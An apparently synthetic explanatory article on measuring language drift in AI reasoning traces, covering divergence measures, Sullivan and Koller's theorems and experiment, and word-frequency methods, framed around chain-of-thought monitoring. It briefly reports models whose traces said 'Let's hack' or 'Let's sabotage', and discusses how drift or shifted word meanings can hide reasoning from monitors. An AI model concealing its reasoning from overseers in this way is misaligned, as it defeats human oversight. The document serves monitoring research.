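# Measuring how far a model's reasoning text has drifted from human writing

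## What it means to compare a body of reasoning text with human writing

Language drift is a change in a language model's wording away from human usage during training. It can show up as odd vocabulary, broken grammar, or familiar words in unfamiliar senses. Researchers look for it mainly in reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, which many papers call its chain of thought. They can ask a human or machine reader to judge how hard each trace is to follow. They can also pool thousands of traces, summarise their language as a whole, and compute how far it is from that of another body of text. The two methods can disagree, particularly when the drift is slow and no single trace looks strange.

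### Why the wording is free to move

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of mostly human writing, and it learns to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) say this training gives the model a strong tendency to use natural language, which carries over when it starts to reason in text. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), developers commonly then fine-tune the model on worked examples of long reasoning before starting reinforcement learning.

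The reinforcement learning is often outcome-based. The model writes a trace and an answer to a problem, and a program checks only the answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes whatever the model wrote on its successful attempts more probable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the expected reward as the probability of the right answer, summed over all the traces that might lead to it. Two traces that lead to that answer equally reliably therefore earn the same expected reward, even if one is in full sentences and the other in terse fragments.

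Suppose a model sometimes writes "pivot" where most people would write "try something else", and its successful attempts at some problems happen to contain "pivot" slightly more often than its failures. Training then makes "pivot" more likely, along with everything else in those attempts, and nothing in the reward reverses this unless the word starts causing wrong answers. A commenter on the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* explains the strange reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3 model this way. The commenter quotes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and argues that such text is hardly more efficient than English, so slow, unopposed drift is the more likely cause. This is a guess about one model's history, unsupported by measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

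*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two constraints on drift. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, and the final answer must stay comprehensible to earn its reward, so the model cannot give up human language altogether. Sullivan and Koller also cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to where the model started. An answer-only reward therefore permits drift, without limit according to their proof, but does not by itself cause it.

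Developers could reward readable traces directly, but Korbak and colleagues warn that training on a trace's content may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. OpenAI said in 2026 that it still aims to avoid grading traces during reinforcement learning, though it had found cases where it did so by accident. It saw no clear harm from those cases but expects that enough such pressure would make traces harder to monitor. Rewarding readability can also affect performance. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model mixed languages in its traces, so when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero's successor, R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward made the traces more readable but slightly lowered performance.

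The comparison matters because people now oversee AI systems partly by reading their reasoning text. A common safeguard for an AI agent is a monitor, usually another language model, that reviews the agent's actions and reasoning text and can step in before harm occurs, as the UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Korbak and colleagues give examples of misbehaving models whose traces contained phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". A monitor that cannot follow the text loses that evidence. But a model whose traces read like human writing can still be hard to oversee, because monitoring has other requirements. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for it to work, including that the trace reflects the computation the model actually performed.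 They report Google DeepMind's assessment that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models even though its traces remain legible.

### From a pile of text to a number

The simplest way to compare two bodies of text is by how often each word occurs in them. For a model's reasoning text, we pool the traces, count the occurrences of each distinct word, and divide each count by the total number of words. The resulting shares add up to 1 and form a distribution over words. The same method works with tokens or n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A distribution over single words ignores order, so shuffling the words in a corpus doesn't change it.

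Gallagher, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Word Shift Graphs*, set out the usual ways to compare two such distributions. One is to subtract the shares word by word. This is easy to read, but it favours common words, whose shares are large enough to differ by a lot, over the rare words that may be more telling. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, works with ratios instead. For distributions P and Q it is

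KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) · ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

with the sum running over every word w. For each word, take the ratio of its share in P to its share in Q, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and weight it by the word's share in P. The total is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Gallagher and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. They also offer an interpretation: the divergence is the extra length per word that a code designed for Q needs when it has to encode text from P.

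Take a corpus with just two words in it, which make up 90% and 10% of the text, and a second corpus in which the same words make up 80% and 20%. Then

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats.

Swapping the corpora gives about 0.044 nats, because the weights now come from the other text. So a reported KL divergence means little unless one knows which text came first. A worse problem is that if a word occurs in P but never in Q, the ratio has a zero denominator and the divergence is infinite. Gallagher and colleagues call the measure brittle for this reason. The problem is acute for reasoning traces, since words missing from the reference text are exactly what one looks for when measuring drift.

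The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by measuring each distribution against the midpoint between them:

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ · (P + Q).

In the example, the midpoint is 85% and 15%. The first corpus is about 0.0109 nats from it and the second about 0.0090, which average to 0.010 nats. Swapping the corpora doesn't change the result. Every word found in either corpus has a nonzero probability in the midpoint, so the result is always finite. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2 (about 0.693 nats, or 1 bit) for corpora with no words in common.

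Whether a divergence of 0.010 is large depends on what the measure gives when nothing has changed. Two random halves of the same corpus differ slightly by chance, so the divergence between them is above zero. That value is the no-drift baseline, and it should be reported alongside any measurement of drift.

The KL formula also works on units much longer than words, such as whole reasoning traces. A language model assigns a probability to each token in turn, and hence to the whole trace. To compare two models, one can sample traces from the first and average the log of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's. In papers, "KL divergence from the base model" usually means this average. Unlike a comparison of word counts, it accounts for order and context. The two measures are also on different scales, so a value of one cannot be used to judge whether a value of the other is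 large.

### Choosing what to compare with

Language drift is defined relative to human writing, so the reference corpus, the fixed body of text that a model's text is compared with, should be human writing. It is hard to decide which human writing to use, because people rarely write out their reasoning at length, and a page of algebra would look very different from a corpus of newspaper articles even if a person wrote it. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is a harder case. It would measure as a very large departure from English prose, but bilingual people switch languages too, and Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether it counts as drift. Human writing is also available only as samples, without probabilities, so nobody can look up how likely people in general would be to produce a given trace.

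The base model, meaning the model before the reinforcement learning under study, is a more convenient reference. Some papers use the term only for a model that has been trained on raw text and not yet fine-tuned on worked examples. Researchers can run the base model on the same problems as the trained model, which keeps the subject matter fixed, and they can read off its probabilities. This comparison shows how much the reinforcement learning changed, but a change doesn't necessarily make the text less like human writing. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school-level arithmetic problems. Before training, all three failed to stop after giving an answer and kept inventing new problems until they reached the length limit. Learning to stop moves a model's output far from the base model's and, if anything, closer to what a person would write.

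Reasoning traces can also stay far from human prose while their divergence from the base model stays near zero. The base model may already have picked up a peculiar style from fine-tuning on another model's traces, and reinforcement learning may leave that style alone. A penalty for diverging from the base model does nothing to reduce this inherited distance. *A Concrete Roadmap* also warns that the penalty would miss a change in what words mean if the sentences stayed conventional, so it might even make concealed reasoning more likely. Word counts would miss such a change too. One of Sullivan and Koller's trained models confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, using entirely ordinary words.

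Comparison with an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, shows when the language changed and how fast. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers might go back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability degrades, and they would need this information to choose one. But comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it is a poor way to catch slow drift. If the rarer word in the two-word corpus rises from 10% to 20% in five steps of two percentage points, the KL divergence between neighbouring checkpoints never exceeds 0.002 nats, and the five divergences add up to 0.008. The divergence between the first checkpoint and the last is 0.037. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, so the divergences between neighbouring checkpoints add up to much less than the total, a problem that comparing every checkpoint with a fixed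 reference avoids.

### One number for the corpus, or one for each trace

KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence between pooled texts are corpus-level measures, which summarize many traces in one number. A per-trace score rates a single trace, for example on readability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) supplies a prompt that any capable language model can use to grade the legibility of traces. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) scored the legibility of traces from 14 models and found that several, including R1-Zero, often lapsed into nonsense before giving a coherent answer. Those scores depend on more than the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the test of DeepSeek's R1 through a different hosting provider and found an average illegibility of 2.30, compared with Jose's 4.30. Pooled measures can have the same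 problem, since they are also computed from text that a particular set-up produced.

Suppose that "pivot" makes up one word in 10,000 of the base model's traces and three in 10,000 after training, and that each trace is 1,000 words long. About one trace in ten contains the word before training, and about one in four does afterwards. A grader who reads one of these traces sees a common English word in a sentence that makes sense, and has no reason to lower the score. But across 10,000 traces, the word's count rises from about 1,000 to about 3,000.

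Averaging legibility grades across a corpus does not help detect changes that graders miss when they read one trace at a time. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish a mean legibility score, on a scale from 0 for unintelligible to 4 for easy to follow. If every trace earns a 4 both before and after training, the mean stays at 4, however many traces are graded. An earlier version of their proposal used the share of reasoning tokens that count as human language, and "pivot" would have passed that test too. They describe drift into non-standard text as immediately apparent on inspection, which is fair for the garbled traces they have in mind but not for the "pivot" case.

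A pooled measure can miss the change. If all the other words keep their proportions to one another, the tripling of "pivot" produces a KL divergence of only about 0.00013 nats between the new corpus and the old. A total that small can easily fall below the no-drift baseline, even though the count for "pivot" shows the change clearly. Gallagher and colleagues argue generally against relying on the single number, and they break a divergence down into each word's contribution so that a reader can see where it comes from.

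Per-trace scores are more useful than pooled measures when the damage is concentrated in a few traces. Suppose one trace in a thousand is gibberish and the rest are perfect. Pooled word frequencies hardly change, and the mean legibility score only falls from 4 to 3.996, but the bad trace stands out by its own low score. A monitor that decides whether to stop an agent needs a score like this for the trace it is checking. It can't judge a particular trace from the tripled count for "pivot", though a developer could use that count to see that the model's vocabulary had begun to change.

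## Defining language drift as a divergence, and what has been proved about it

In October 2026 Sullivan and Koller defined language drift as a KL divergence between human language and a model's language. They proved three theorems about how training affects it and ran an experiment on small models. The proofs are sound, but this divergence doesn't quite measure what people usually mean by strange reasoning text, because a model can score high while writing only ordinary sentences, or low while writing a fair amount of nonsense.

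### The definition

Sullivan and Koller assume that there is a human language distribution, H. For any prompt x, H gives the probability that a person would write a particular reasoning trace z followed by a particular answer y. It can be specific to a kind of task, such as mathematical reasoning. Nobody can compute H, and the proofs don't need its values, only that it exists and stays the same throughout training. A model π also gives a probability to every pair of trace and answer. For a single prompt, the divergence between the two is

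KL(H ‖ π) = Σ H(z, y | x) · ln( H(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) )

with the sum running over all possible pairs. The model's language drift is the average of this value over the prompts that people would write.

Because H comes first, the sum weights each text by how often people write it. Texts that people often write and the model almost never writes therefore add a lot to the total, while texts that the model often writes and people almost never write add next to nothing. Sullivan and Koller liken drift to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys an old skill, in this case writing out reasoning as people do. They focus on new ways of writing that are still coherent, and exclude some behaviour that others might call drift, such as a model repeating one token because a flawed reward happens to favour it.

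### Three theorems

The proofs assume that H, the fine-tuning data, and every model give each possible text a probability above zero, and that vocabulary and text length are finite. They also assume that the answer key for each problem does not assign all answers the same probability of being right. The reward depends only on the answer.

Here, a training run means a sequence of checkpoints. In reinforcement learning, the expected reward must never fall from one checkpoint to the next. In supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, the cross-entropy must never rise. Cross-entropy is the average over the examples of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives each example. This definition leaves out everything else about training, including the fact that real updates are small.

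With an answer-only reward, drift has no upper limit (Theorem 1). To prove this, Sullivan and Koller choose the trace that people would be least likely to write for each problem, and imagine a model that always writes this trace and then gives the best answer. They blend it with the starting model, so that the blend behaves like the starting model with probability 1/(n + 1) and like the imagined model otherwise. The blend's expected reward is at least as high as the starting model's, so a single jump from the starting model to the blend counts as a valid training run. As n grows, the blend's probability of writing any trace except the chosen one approaches zero. The probability that people write those other traces stays fixed, so the log-ratios in the formula grow without limit.

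In that last step, the drift would still go to infinity if the imaginary model always wrote the most common human trace instead of a strange one, because it would still have stopped writing everything else. The theorem does reflect a real gap in the reward, which does not depend on how a trace is worded. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the reward does not depend on variety either. A model that is always right earns the maximum whether it repeats one correct output forever or keeps all the variety of the base model's correct outputs.

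Under supervised fine-tuning, drift does have an upper limit (Theorem 2). Let D be the distribution that the worked examples come from. The proof splits the drift for a prompt into two parts:

KL(H ‖ π) = KL(H ‖ D) + the average, over human text, of ln( D / π )

Training cannot change KL(H ‖ D), since neither distribution depends on the model. The remaining average is at most a fixed multiple of KL(D ‖ π) plus a constant. Fine-tuning never raises the cross-entropy, so KL(D ‖ π), averaged over the training prompts, never exceeds its starting value. The remaining average therefore has an upper bound that is fixed before training begins.

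The ceiling may be too high to be very reassuring. The multiple in the proof is the largest ratio of H to D over all possible texts. If every token of a 200-token text is twice as likely in human writing as in the worked examples, the ratio for that text is 2^200, or about 10^60. D may also be far from human prose, for instance when the examples show a model using software tools. Sullivan and Koller accept that a fine-tuning run can drift further than a reinforcement learning run on the same task. Their theorems compare only the largest drift that each kind of training allows.

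For any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward (Theorem 3). The best possible model always gives the best answer, so it assigns zero probability to the other answers people sometimes write, and its drift is infinite. Blending a little of this model into the best model under the cap raises the reward. The blend must therefore exceed the cap, since no model under the cap earns more than the best one. The blend's drift is still finite, because the capped model's share of the blend gives every text a nonzero probability.

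Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers who use this kind of training on frontier tasks cannot make traces easier to monitor without harming performance. They add that they don't know how steep the trade-off is, and that a small amount of drift may be enough to reach any accuracy a developer wants in practice.

### What the order of the distributions changes

Suppose that at some point in an argument people write "so x is 4" and "which makes x 4" equally often, and that a model uses the first phrasing every time except once in a million. Its drift is

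0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.999999) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.000001) ≈ −0.35 + 6.56 ≈ 6.2 nats.

A reader would find nothing wrong with the repetitive model's sentences. Suppose a second model writes like a person except that, at one point in the text, it produces a nonsense token 1% of the time, where people would write it once in a billion times. Its drift there is about 0.01 nats, almost all of it because every other token is 1% less likely. The nonsense itself adds almost nothing. Even if the model produced nonsense half the time at that point, the drift would be only 0.69 nats, about a ninth of the repetitive model's score.

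Reversing the order gives KL(π ‖ H), which weights each text by how often the model writes it. The nonsense token then scores about 0.15 nats at a rate of 1% and about 9.7 nats at a rate of 50%, and the repetitive phrasing scores 0.69 nats.

These figures are for a single choice. Sullivan and Koller's definition covers whole traces, and the divergences of independent choices add up. A model with a 1% chance of nonsense at each of 1,000 positions would score about 10 nats in their order and about 150 in the reverse order. Their measure would therefore detect the nonsense in a long enough trace, but it would also increase at every point where the model had settled on one of several normal phrasings.

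For small changes in the frequency of words that both corpora already use, the order of the corpora makes little difference. Putting the old corpus first in the "pivot" example gives about 0.00009 nats instead of 0.00013, so the change is no easier to see.

In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) connect the two orders with two ways in which a model's text can differ from human text. The model may write things that people are unlikely to write, which KL(π ‖ H) measures, or fail to write things that people do write, which KL(H ‖ π) measures. Sullivan and Koller's definition is of the second kind, although their examples of drift and their concern about monitoring are mostly about the first. Pillutla and colleagues also point out that measures based on the probability a model assigns to human text don't use the model's own text. The same is true of Sullivan and Koller's definition,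 even though a monitor has to read what the model writes. One could tell which of two checkpoints had drifted further by comparing the probabilities they assign to human-written traces, without generating any traces.

The order also affects whether a high divergence can be attributed to particular traces. KL(π ‖ H) averages the log-ratio of the model's probability to the human probability over the model's own traces, so if H were available, a developer could score each trace and find the worst. KL(H ‖ π) averages over human texts, so a high value does not identify anything the model wrote.

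Some of the contrast between the two kinds of training also comes from the order of the distributions in the KL divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning minimises a divergence that puts the target distribution first, while reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base model minimises one that puts the model being trained first. Sullivan and Koller's measure uses the same order as the fine-tuning objective, so a limit on that objective gives a limit on drift.

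Theorem 1 would fail if the order of the divergence were reversed. There are finitely many texts and H gives each a probability above zero, so KL(π ‖ H) cannot exceed the log of one over the smallest of those probabilities, whatever the training. For traces of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this bound is at least 10,800 nats, which is large enough to allow traces made entirely of gibberish. An answer-only reward therefore leaves the wording free whichever order is used.

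A similar mismatch means that a small penalty for diverging from the base model does not guarantee a small drift score. Dymetman writes the usual penalty as proportional to KL(π ‖ base), with the trained model π first. Suppose that people and the base model both use some phrase 1% of the time. If the trained model drops the phrase almost entirely, that adds only about 0.01 nats to the KL divergence, but drift in Sullivan and Koller's sense grows without limit as the model's use of the phrase approaches zero.

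Narrowing of the kind seen in the repetitive model is common. Dymetman cites growing evidence that models trained on right-or-wrong rewards lose variety. They solve more problems than the base model when given one attempt at each, but sometimes fewer when given many. He reproduces the effect in a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Each token the model writes depends only on the one before it, so the model cannot represent the rule in general. With a fairly weak penalty, training puts 97% of its output on the three sequences that repeat a single token. With a weaker penalty, over 99% goes to one sequence.

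Dymetman also measures how far this model ends up from the base model's correct outputs, taken in their original proportions. The KL divergence is about 6.3 nats when those outputs come first, as H does in Sullivan and Koller's definition. Another model with the same limitation reaches about 1.0 nats but is much less accurate. Swapping the two distributions in the KL penalty may not prevent the narrowing. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, both orders tend to make a concentrated distribution the goal of training when the penalty is weak and all correct outputs earn the same reward. A trained model could therefore get a high drift score just from losing variety.

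### Whether accuracy requires strange text

The proof of Theorem 3 puts no condition on the perfect model's traces, which could be exactly the traces people write. Suppose that people reason soundly about some problem but copy down the wrong final answer 5% of the time. A model writes the same traces with the same frequencies, so someone who read only the traces could not tell it from a person, but it makes the copying mistake only once in a million times. Its drift is 0.49 nats, all of it from the answers. If it makes the mistake once in a trillion times, the drift is 1.18 nats, and if it never makes it, the drift is infinite.

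Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They agree that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this still counts as language drift. On a problem that people struggle to solve, human text consists mostly of mistaken traces followed by wrong answers. A model that kept those traces but attached correct answers would be using the words in a new sense, because the reasoning as people understand it would lead to a different answer.

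This is a good reply for very hard problems, but it doesn't apply to the copying mistakes, where the trace already supports the right answer. It also leaves out another option, which is for the model to write only the human traces that succeed. Dymetman calls the base model's version of this the filtered model. It removes the base model's wrong outputs and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Of all perfectly accurate models, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, KL(model ‖ base), which equals −ln A, where A is the base model's accuracy. The same algebra works with H in place of the base model. A model can therefore be right every time with a divergence from H of 0.69 nats on a problem people solve half the time, or 6.9 nats on one they solve one time in a thousand.

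The smallest divergence from H at which a model can reach a given accuracy has a simple formula in both orders. If people are right with probability a and the model with probability m, then with H first it is

a · ln(a / m) + (1 − a) · ln( (1 − a) / (1 − m) )

and exchanging a and m gives the value with the model first, which is the order Dymetman uses for the base model. For a problem that people get right half the time, the values in nats are:

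| Model's accuracy | KL(H ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ H) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99.9999% | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |

In either order, the way to reach the target with the smallest divergence is to keep the human outputs but make the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely, so no sentence has to become less human. Theorem 3 relies on the infinite entry in the table. It would fail with the order reversed, because a cap of 0.69 nats would then allow perfect accuracy on this problem.

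Sullivan and Koller's reply is somewhat more convincing when people almost never succeed. The few correct human answers may then be mostly lucky guesses after faulty reasoning, and a model that copied those outputs would produce the mismatch between trace and answer that the reply describes. To give sound reasoning for such an answer, the model would need traces that people have hardly ever written, though these could still be in plain English, as a new mathematical proof usually is.

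A more informative theorem would state how much divergence a given improvement requires. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves one for divergence from the base model. When training maximises reward minus λ times KL(π ‖ base), the best possible gain in reward is exactly λ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the optimal model and the base model, one in each order. The first row of the table can be used to check this, with the base model in place of H. The optimal model has an accuracy of 90% when λ is about 0.455. The two divergences add up to 0.88, and 0.455 times 0.88 is 0.40, which is the gain from 50% to 90%.

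Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared real methods with this limit, on a safety task and a summarisation task. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, earned much less reward than their divergence from the base model allowed. Sampling several outputs and keeping the best came close to the limit. Training can evidently move a model further than the reward requires, so the minimum in the table is a poor guide to how much a model will drift.

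Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's R1 as practical support for Theorem 3, because rewarding the model for keeping to one language slightly lowered its performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model that found no such loss. Rewarding accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency restored it without lowering accuracy. Neither result tests the theorem, which is compatible with a trade-off too small to notice, but the second shows that traces can be made more regular without a measurable loss of accuracy.

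### The experiment

Sullivan and Koller then trained three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a dataset of school-level maths word problems. They chose models that had only been pretrained, partly because such models are bad at these problems, so an easy dataset could stand in for a frontier task. GSM8K also has the advantage of including worked solutions for supervised fine-tuning.

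For each model, Sullivan and Koller searched for the best settings for reinforcement learning and for fine-tuning, then repeated the best run of each kind with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all. For reinforcement learning they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. These algorithms sample a group of attempts at each problem and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. From each run, they kept the checkpoint that did best on 128 held-out problems.

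Fine-tuning reached higher accuracy than reinforcement learning for Llama and Gemma, and lower accuracy for Qwen, so a difference in legibility might just reflect a difference in accuracy. To control for this, they also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. For each seed, they took the more accurate method's run and chose the checkpoint closest in accuracy to the other method's run.

Sullivan and Koller could not measure drift as they had defined it, because H is unknown, and even the full KL divergence between two language models takes too much computation. They instead measured how legible the reasoning traces were to other models. Each trained model answered the held-out problems, and they cut its traces off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of their length. Three small instruction-following models then read each partial trace, without seeing the problem, and guessed the final answer.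 A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The three readers have presumably drifted from human language too, but Sullivan and Koller argue that they are very unlikely to have drifted in the same way, and that their average is therefore a rough stand-in for a human reader.

The table gives the accuracies and the legibility gaps. Each gap is the area under the curve of the difference between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning across the ten cut-off points. A negative gap means the reinforcement learning traces were harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller do not state the scale of these areas, so the values can be used to compare models but are not percentage points.

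| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy before training, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility gap, matched performance | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Gap with sibling runs as readers, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
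| Gap with sibling runs as readers, matched performance | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The two rows for untrained models reflect their failure to stop after the first answer. The reward depended only on the last answer, so a model that already got the first one right could earn it by learning to stop. If either answer counts, Qwen was right 61% of the time before training, and Sullivan and Koller attribute about two-thirds of its improvement to learning to stop. Llama and Gemma were right only 8% and 3% of the time, so they had to learn something new.

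Sullivan and Koller set out to test the hypothesis that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. Where a model can succeed by drawing out what it already does, they expect reinforcement learning to keep it close to the base model, in line with a principle known as RL's Razor. Their results fit the hypothesis. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning became harder to read than that of their fine-tuned counterparts, and Qwen's did not. They attribute Gemma's smaller gap to its low success rate, which gave the algorithm few correct attempts to learn from and so changed the model less. But the comparison sets Qwen alone against two other models, so any other difference between Qwen and those two could explain the result equally well. Training a single model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks would be a better test.

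The legibility test also measures more than language. Even if two traces are in perfect English, the one that reaches its final calculation early is easier for the reader than the one that reaches it in the last line. The example traces suggest that this could affect the results, since the trained Llama model often restates the facts of the problem one by one before combining them. Fine-tuning also taught the models to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions, so the gap shows how reinforcement learning differs from that style of solution rather than from how the models wrote before training.

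Human-written solutions to the held-out problems would have been enough to estimate the difference in drift between two models, a comparison closer to the definition. This difference depends only on the probabilities the models give to human text, because the unknown part of the formula is the same for both and cancels out. The fine-tuned models would have had an advantage on solutions in the GSM8K style, though, so a fair comparison would need human solutions from another source.

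In a further test, each run read the traces of the four other runs of the same model with the same kind of training. For Llama and Gemma, the runs trained with reinforcement learning read each other's traces less well than the fine-tuned runs did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, since runs that had drifted towards the same dialect should have read each other's traces well. They warn that even a model trained on the same tasks as another may not be able to monitor it.

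The evidence for separate directions is weaker than the evidence for lower legibility. Traces that are hard for everyone will be hard for siblings too, whichever direction they drifted in. For both Llama and Gemma, the gap was smaller with sibling readers than with outside readers, which could mean that the runs shared some habits. The readers' abilities also differ between the two kinds of training, and at the best checkpoints the more accurate group had the advantage in all three models. Matching performance reduces that problem, and the signs stayed the same. Having each run read its own traces would also have helped, since a private dialect should be easier for the model that developed it.

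Sullivan and Koller also checked whether the models used their traces to reach their answers. For nearly all runs, the probability a model gave to its final answer rose as it saw more of its own trace. When they swapped in traces of similar length from other problems, the probability of the original answer fell by around 0.9 in Qwen's reinforcement learning runs and around 0.6 in Llama's, but by only 0.05 in one fine-tuned Gemma run. So for most of these models, the content of the trace affected the answer.

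The traces that Sullivan and Koller print are mildly odd. One problem asks for two fewer than 25, and the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning writes "2 - 25 = 23". The equation is false but the answer is right, as if the minus sign had come to mean "fewer than". A Gemma model writes that the first 15 minutes of a traffic jam "is 30 cars". All the words are common, and a grader reading one trace at a time might take each case for a slip. The Llama model also repeatedly uses sentences that begin with "The number of", which would be easier to notice in counts pooled across traces than in any one trace. Sullivan and Koller offer these examples as anecdotes and did not count such patterns.

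They acknowledge that they used only small models and a single dataset, and that none of their traces were nearly as illegible as the reasoning reported from some frontier models. They did not test Theorem 3, but plan to in a later version of the paper. They would have to cap drift during training, using a proxy for KL(H ‖ π), and measure the effect on accuracy.

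## Counting words, n-grams and new tokens

Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift uses human probabilities that nobody can look up. Counting words requires only the model's traces, not access to the model, and it shows which words changed. But it also gives a positive divergence between almost any two samples, even two from the same checkpoint, and lists words that seem to have changed when none has.

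### From traces to counts

To compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, a developer has both checkpoints answer the same set of prompts, with the same number of answers per prompt, sampling settings and length limit. If the prompts differed, a few extra problems about trains would look like a change in the model's vocabulary.

The developer then strips out code and formulas, since their digits and variable names depend mostly on the problem. This step can also remove evidence of drift. For example, a filter for equations would delete the Llama model's odd use of the minus sign in "2 - 25 = 23", which it wrote for "two fewer than 25". It is safer to count the stripped material separately and report its share of the text.

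A program splits what remains into units. Using the model's own tokens requires no further decisions about where to split, but a tokeniser may have separate entries for "pivot", "Pivot" and "pivot" with a space in front, and it breaks rare words into pieces. Splitting at spaces and punctuation gives whole words. Converting everything to lower case merges "Pivot" with "pivot" but loses some distinctions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, point out that only the capital letter distinguishes the pronoun "I" from the loop variable "i".

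Raw counts depend on how much each model writes. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) shows this problem using US Senate speeches on abortion. Subtracting one party's raw counts from the other's made "the", "of" and "and" appear to be Republican words. Training can lengthen traces, which also raises the counts of common words. Dividing each count by the total number of words corrects for this, but long traces still influence a pooled corpus more than short ones. If one trace gets stuck in a loop and repeats "wait" 10,000 times, those repetitions account for 1% of a million-word corpus. Recording how many traces contain each word reveals such cases.

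Some researchers count only words they have chosen in advance. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) tracks the frequency of transitional words over training, as a sign of how much a model deliberates. Two versions of a training method that rewards a model's own certainty ended with the lowest frequency. The frequency is hard to interpret alone, because very frequent transitions can mean that the model keeps overturning its conclusions. Counting a short list of words also misses changes in words that aren't on the list.

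### Which words changed most

With counts for the whole vocabulary, the developer can compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence. An equivalent way to write it uses the entropy H, which measures how unpredictable a randomly drawn word is:

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ · H(P) − ½ · H(Q), where H(P) = −Σ P(w) · ln P(w)

and M is again the midpoint of P and Q. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, give it a concrete meaning: it is the average amount of information that one randomly drawn word provides about which of the two corpora it came from. Each word's contribution to the total is

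½ · P(w) · ln( P(w) / M(w) ) + ½ · Q(w) · ln( Q(w) / M(w) )

which is never negative. According to *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (2015), a small change in a very common word can contribute a lot, and so can a large change in an uncommon or entirely new one.

The log-likelihood test looks at one word at a time. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, proposed it for text because the usual tests assume that counts follow a bell curve, which fails badly for rare words. Suppose the word occurs k₁ times among n₁ words in one corpus and k₂ times among n₂ words in the other. The statistic is

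G² = 2 · [ ln L(p₁, k₁, n₁) + ln L(p₂, k₂, n₂) − ln L(p, k₁, n₁) − ln L(p, k₂, n₂) ]

where L(p, k, n) = p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), p₁ and p₂ are the word's shares in the two corpora, and p is its share in both together. G² is large when two separate rates explain the counts much better than a single shared rate. If nothing has changed and the word isn't too rare, it exceeds 6.63 about 1% of the time.

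Monroe and colleagues prefer a measure based on the odds of using a word as opposed to any other word. They add a small number a to each count, so that a word missing from one corpus doesn't produce an infinite ratio. With A as the sum of these additions over the whole vocabulary, the smoothed log-odds ratio is

δ = ln( (k₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − k₂ − a) ) − ln( (k₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − k₁ − a) )

The variance of δ is roughly 1/(k₁ + a) + 1/(k₂ + a). Dividing δ by the square root of this variance gives a z-score, which they recommend for ranking words.

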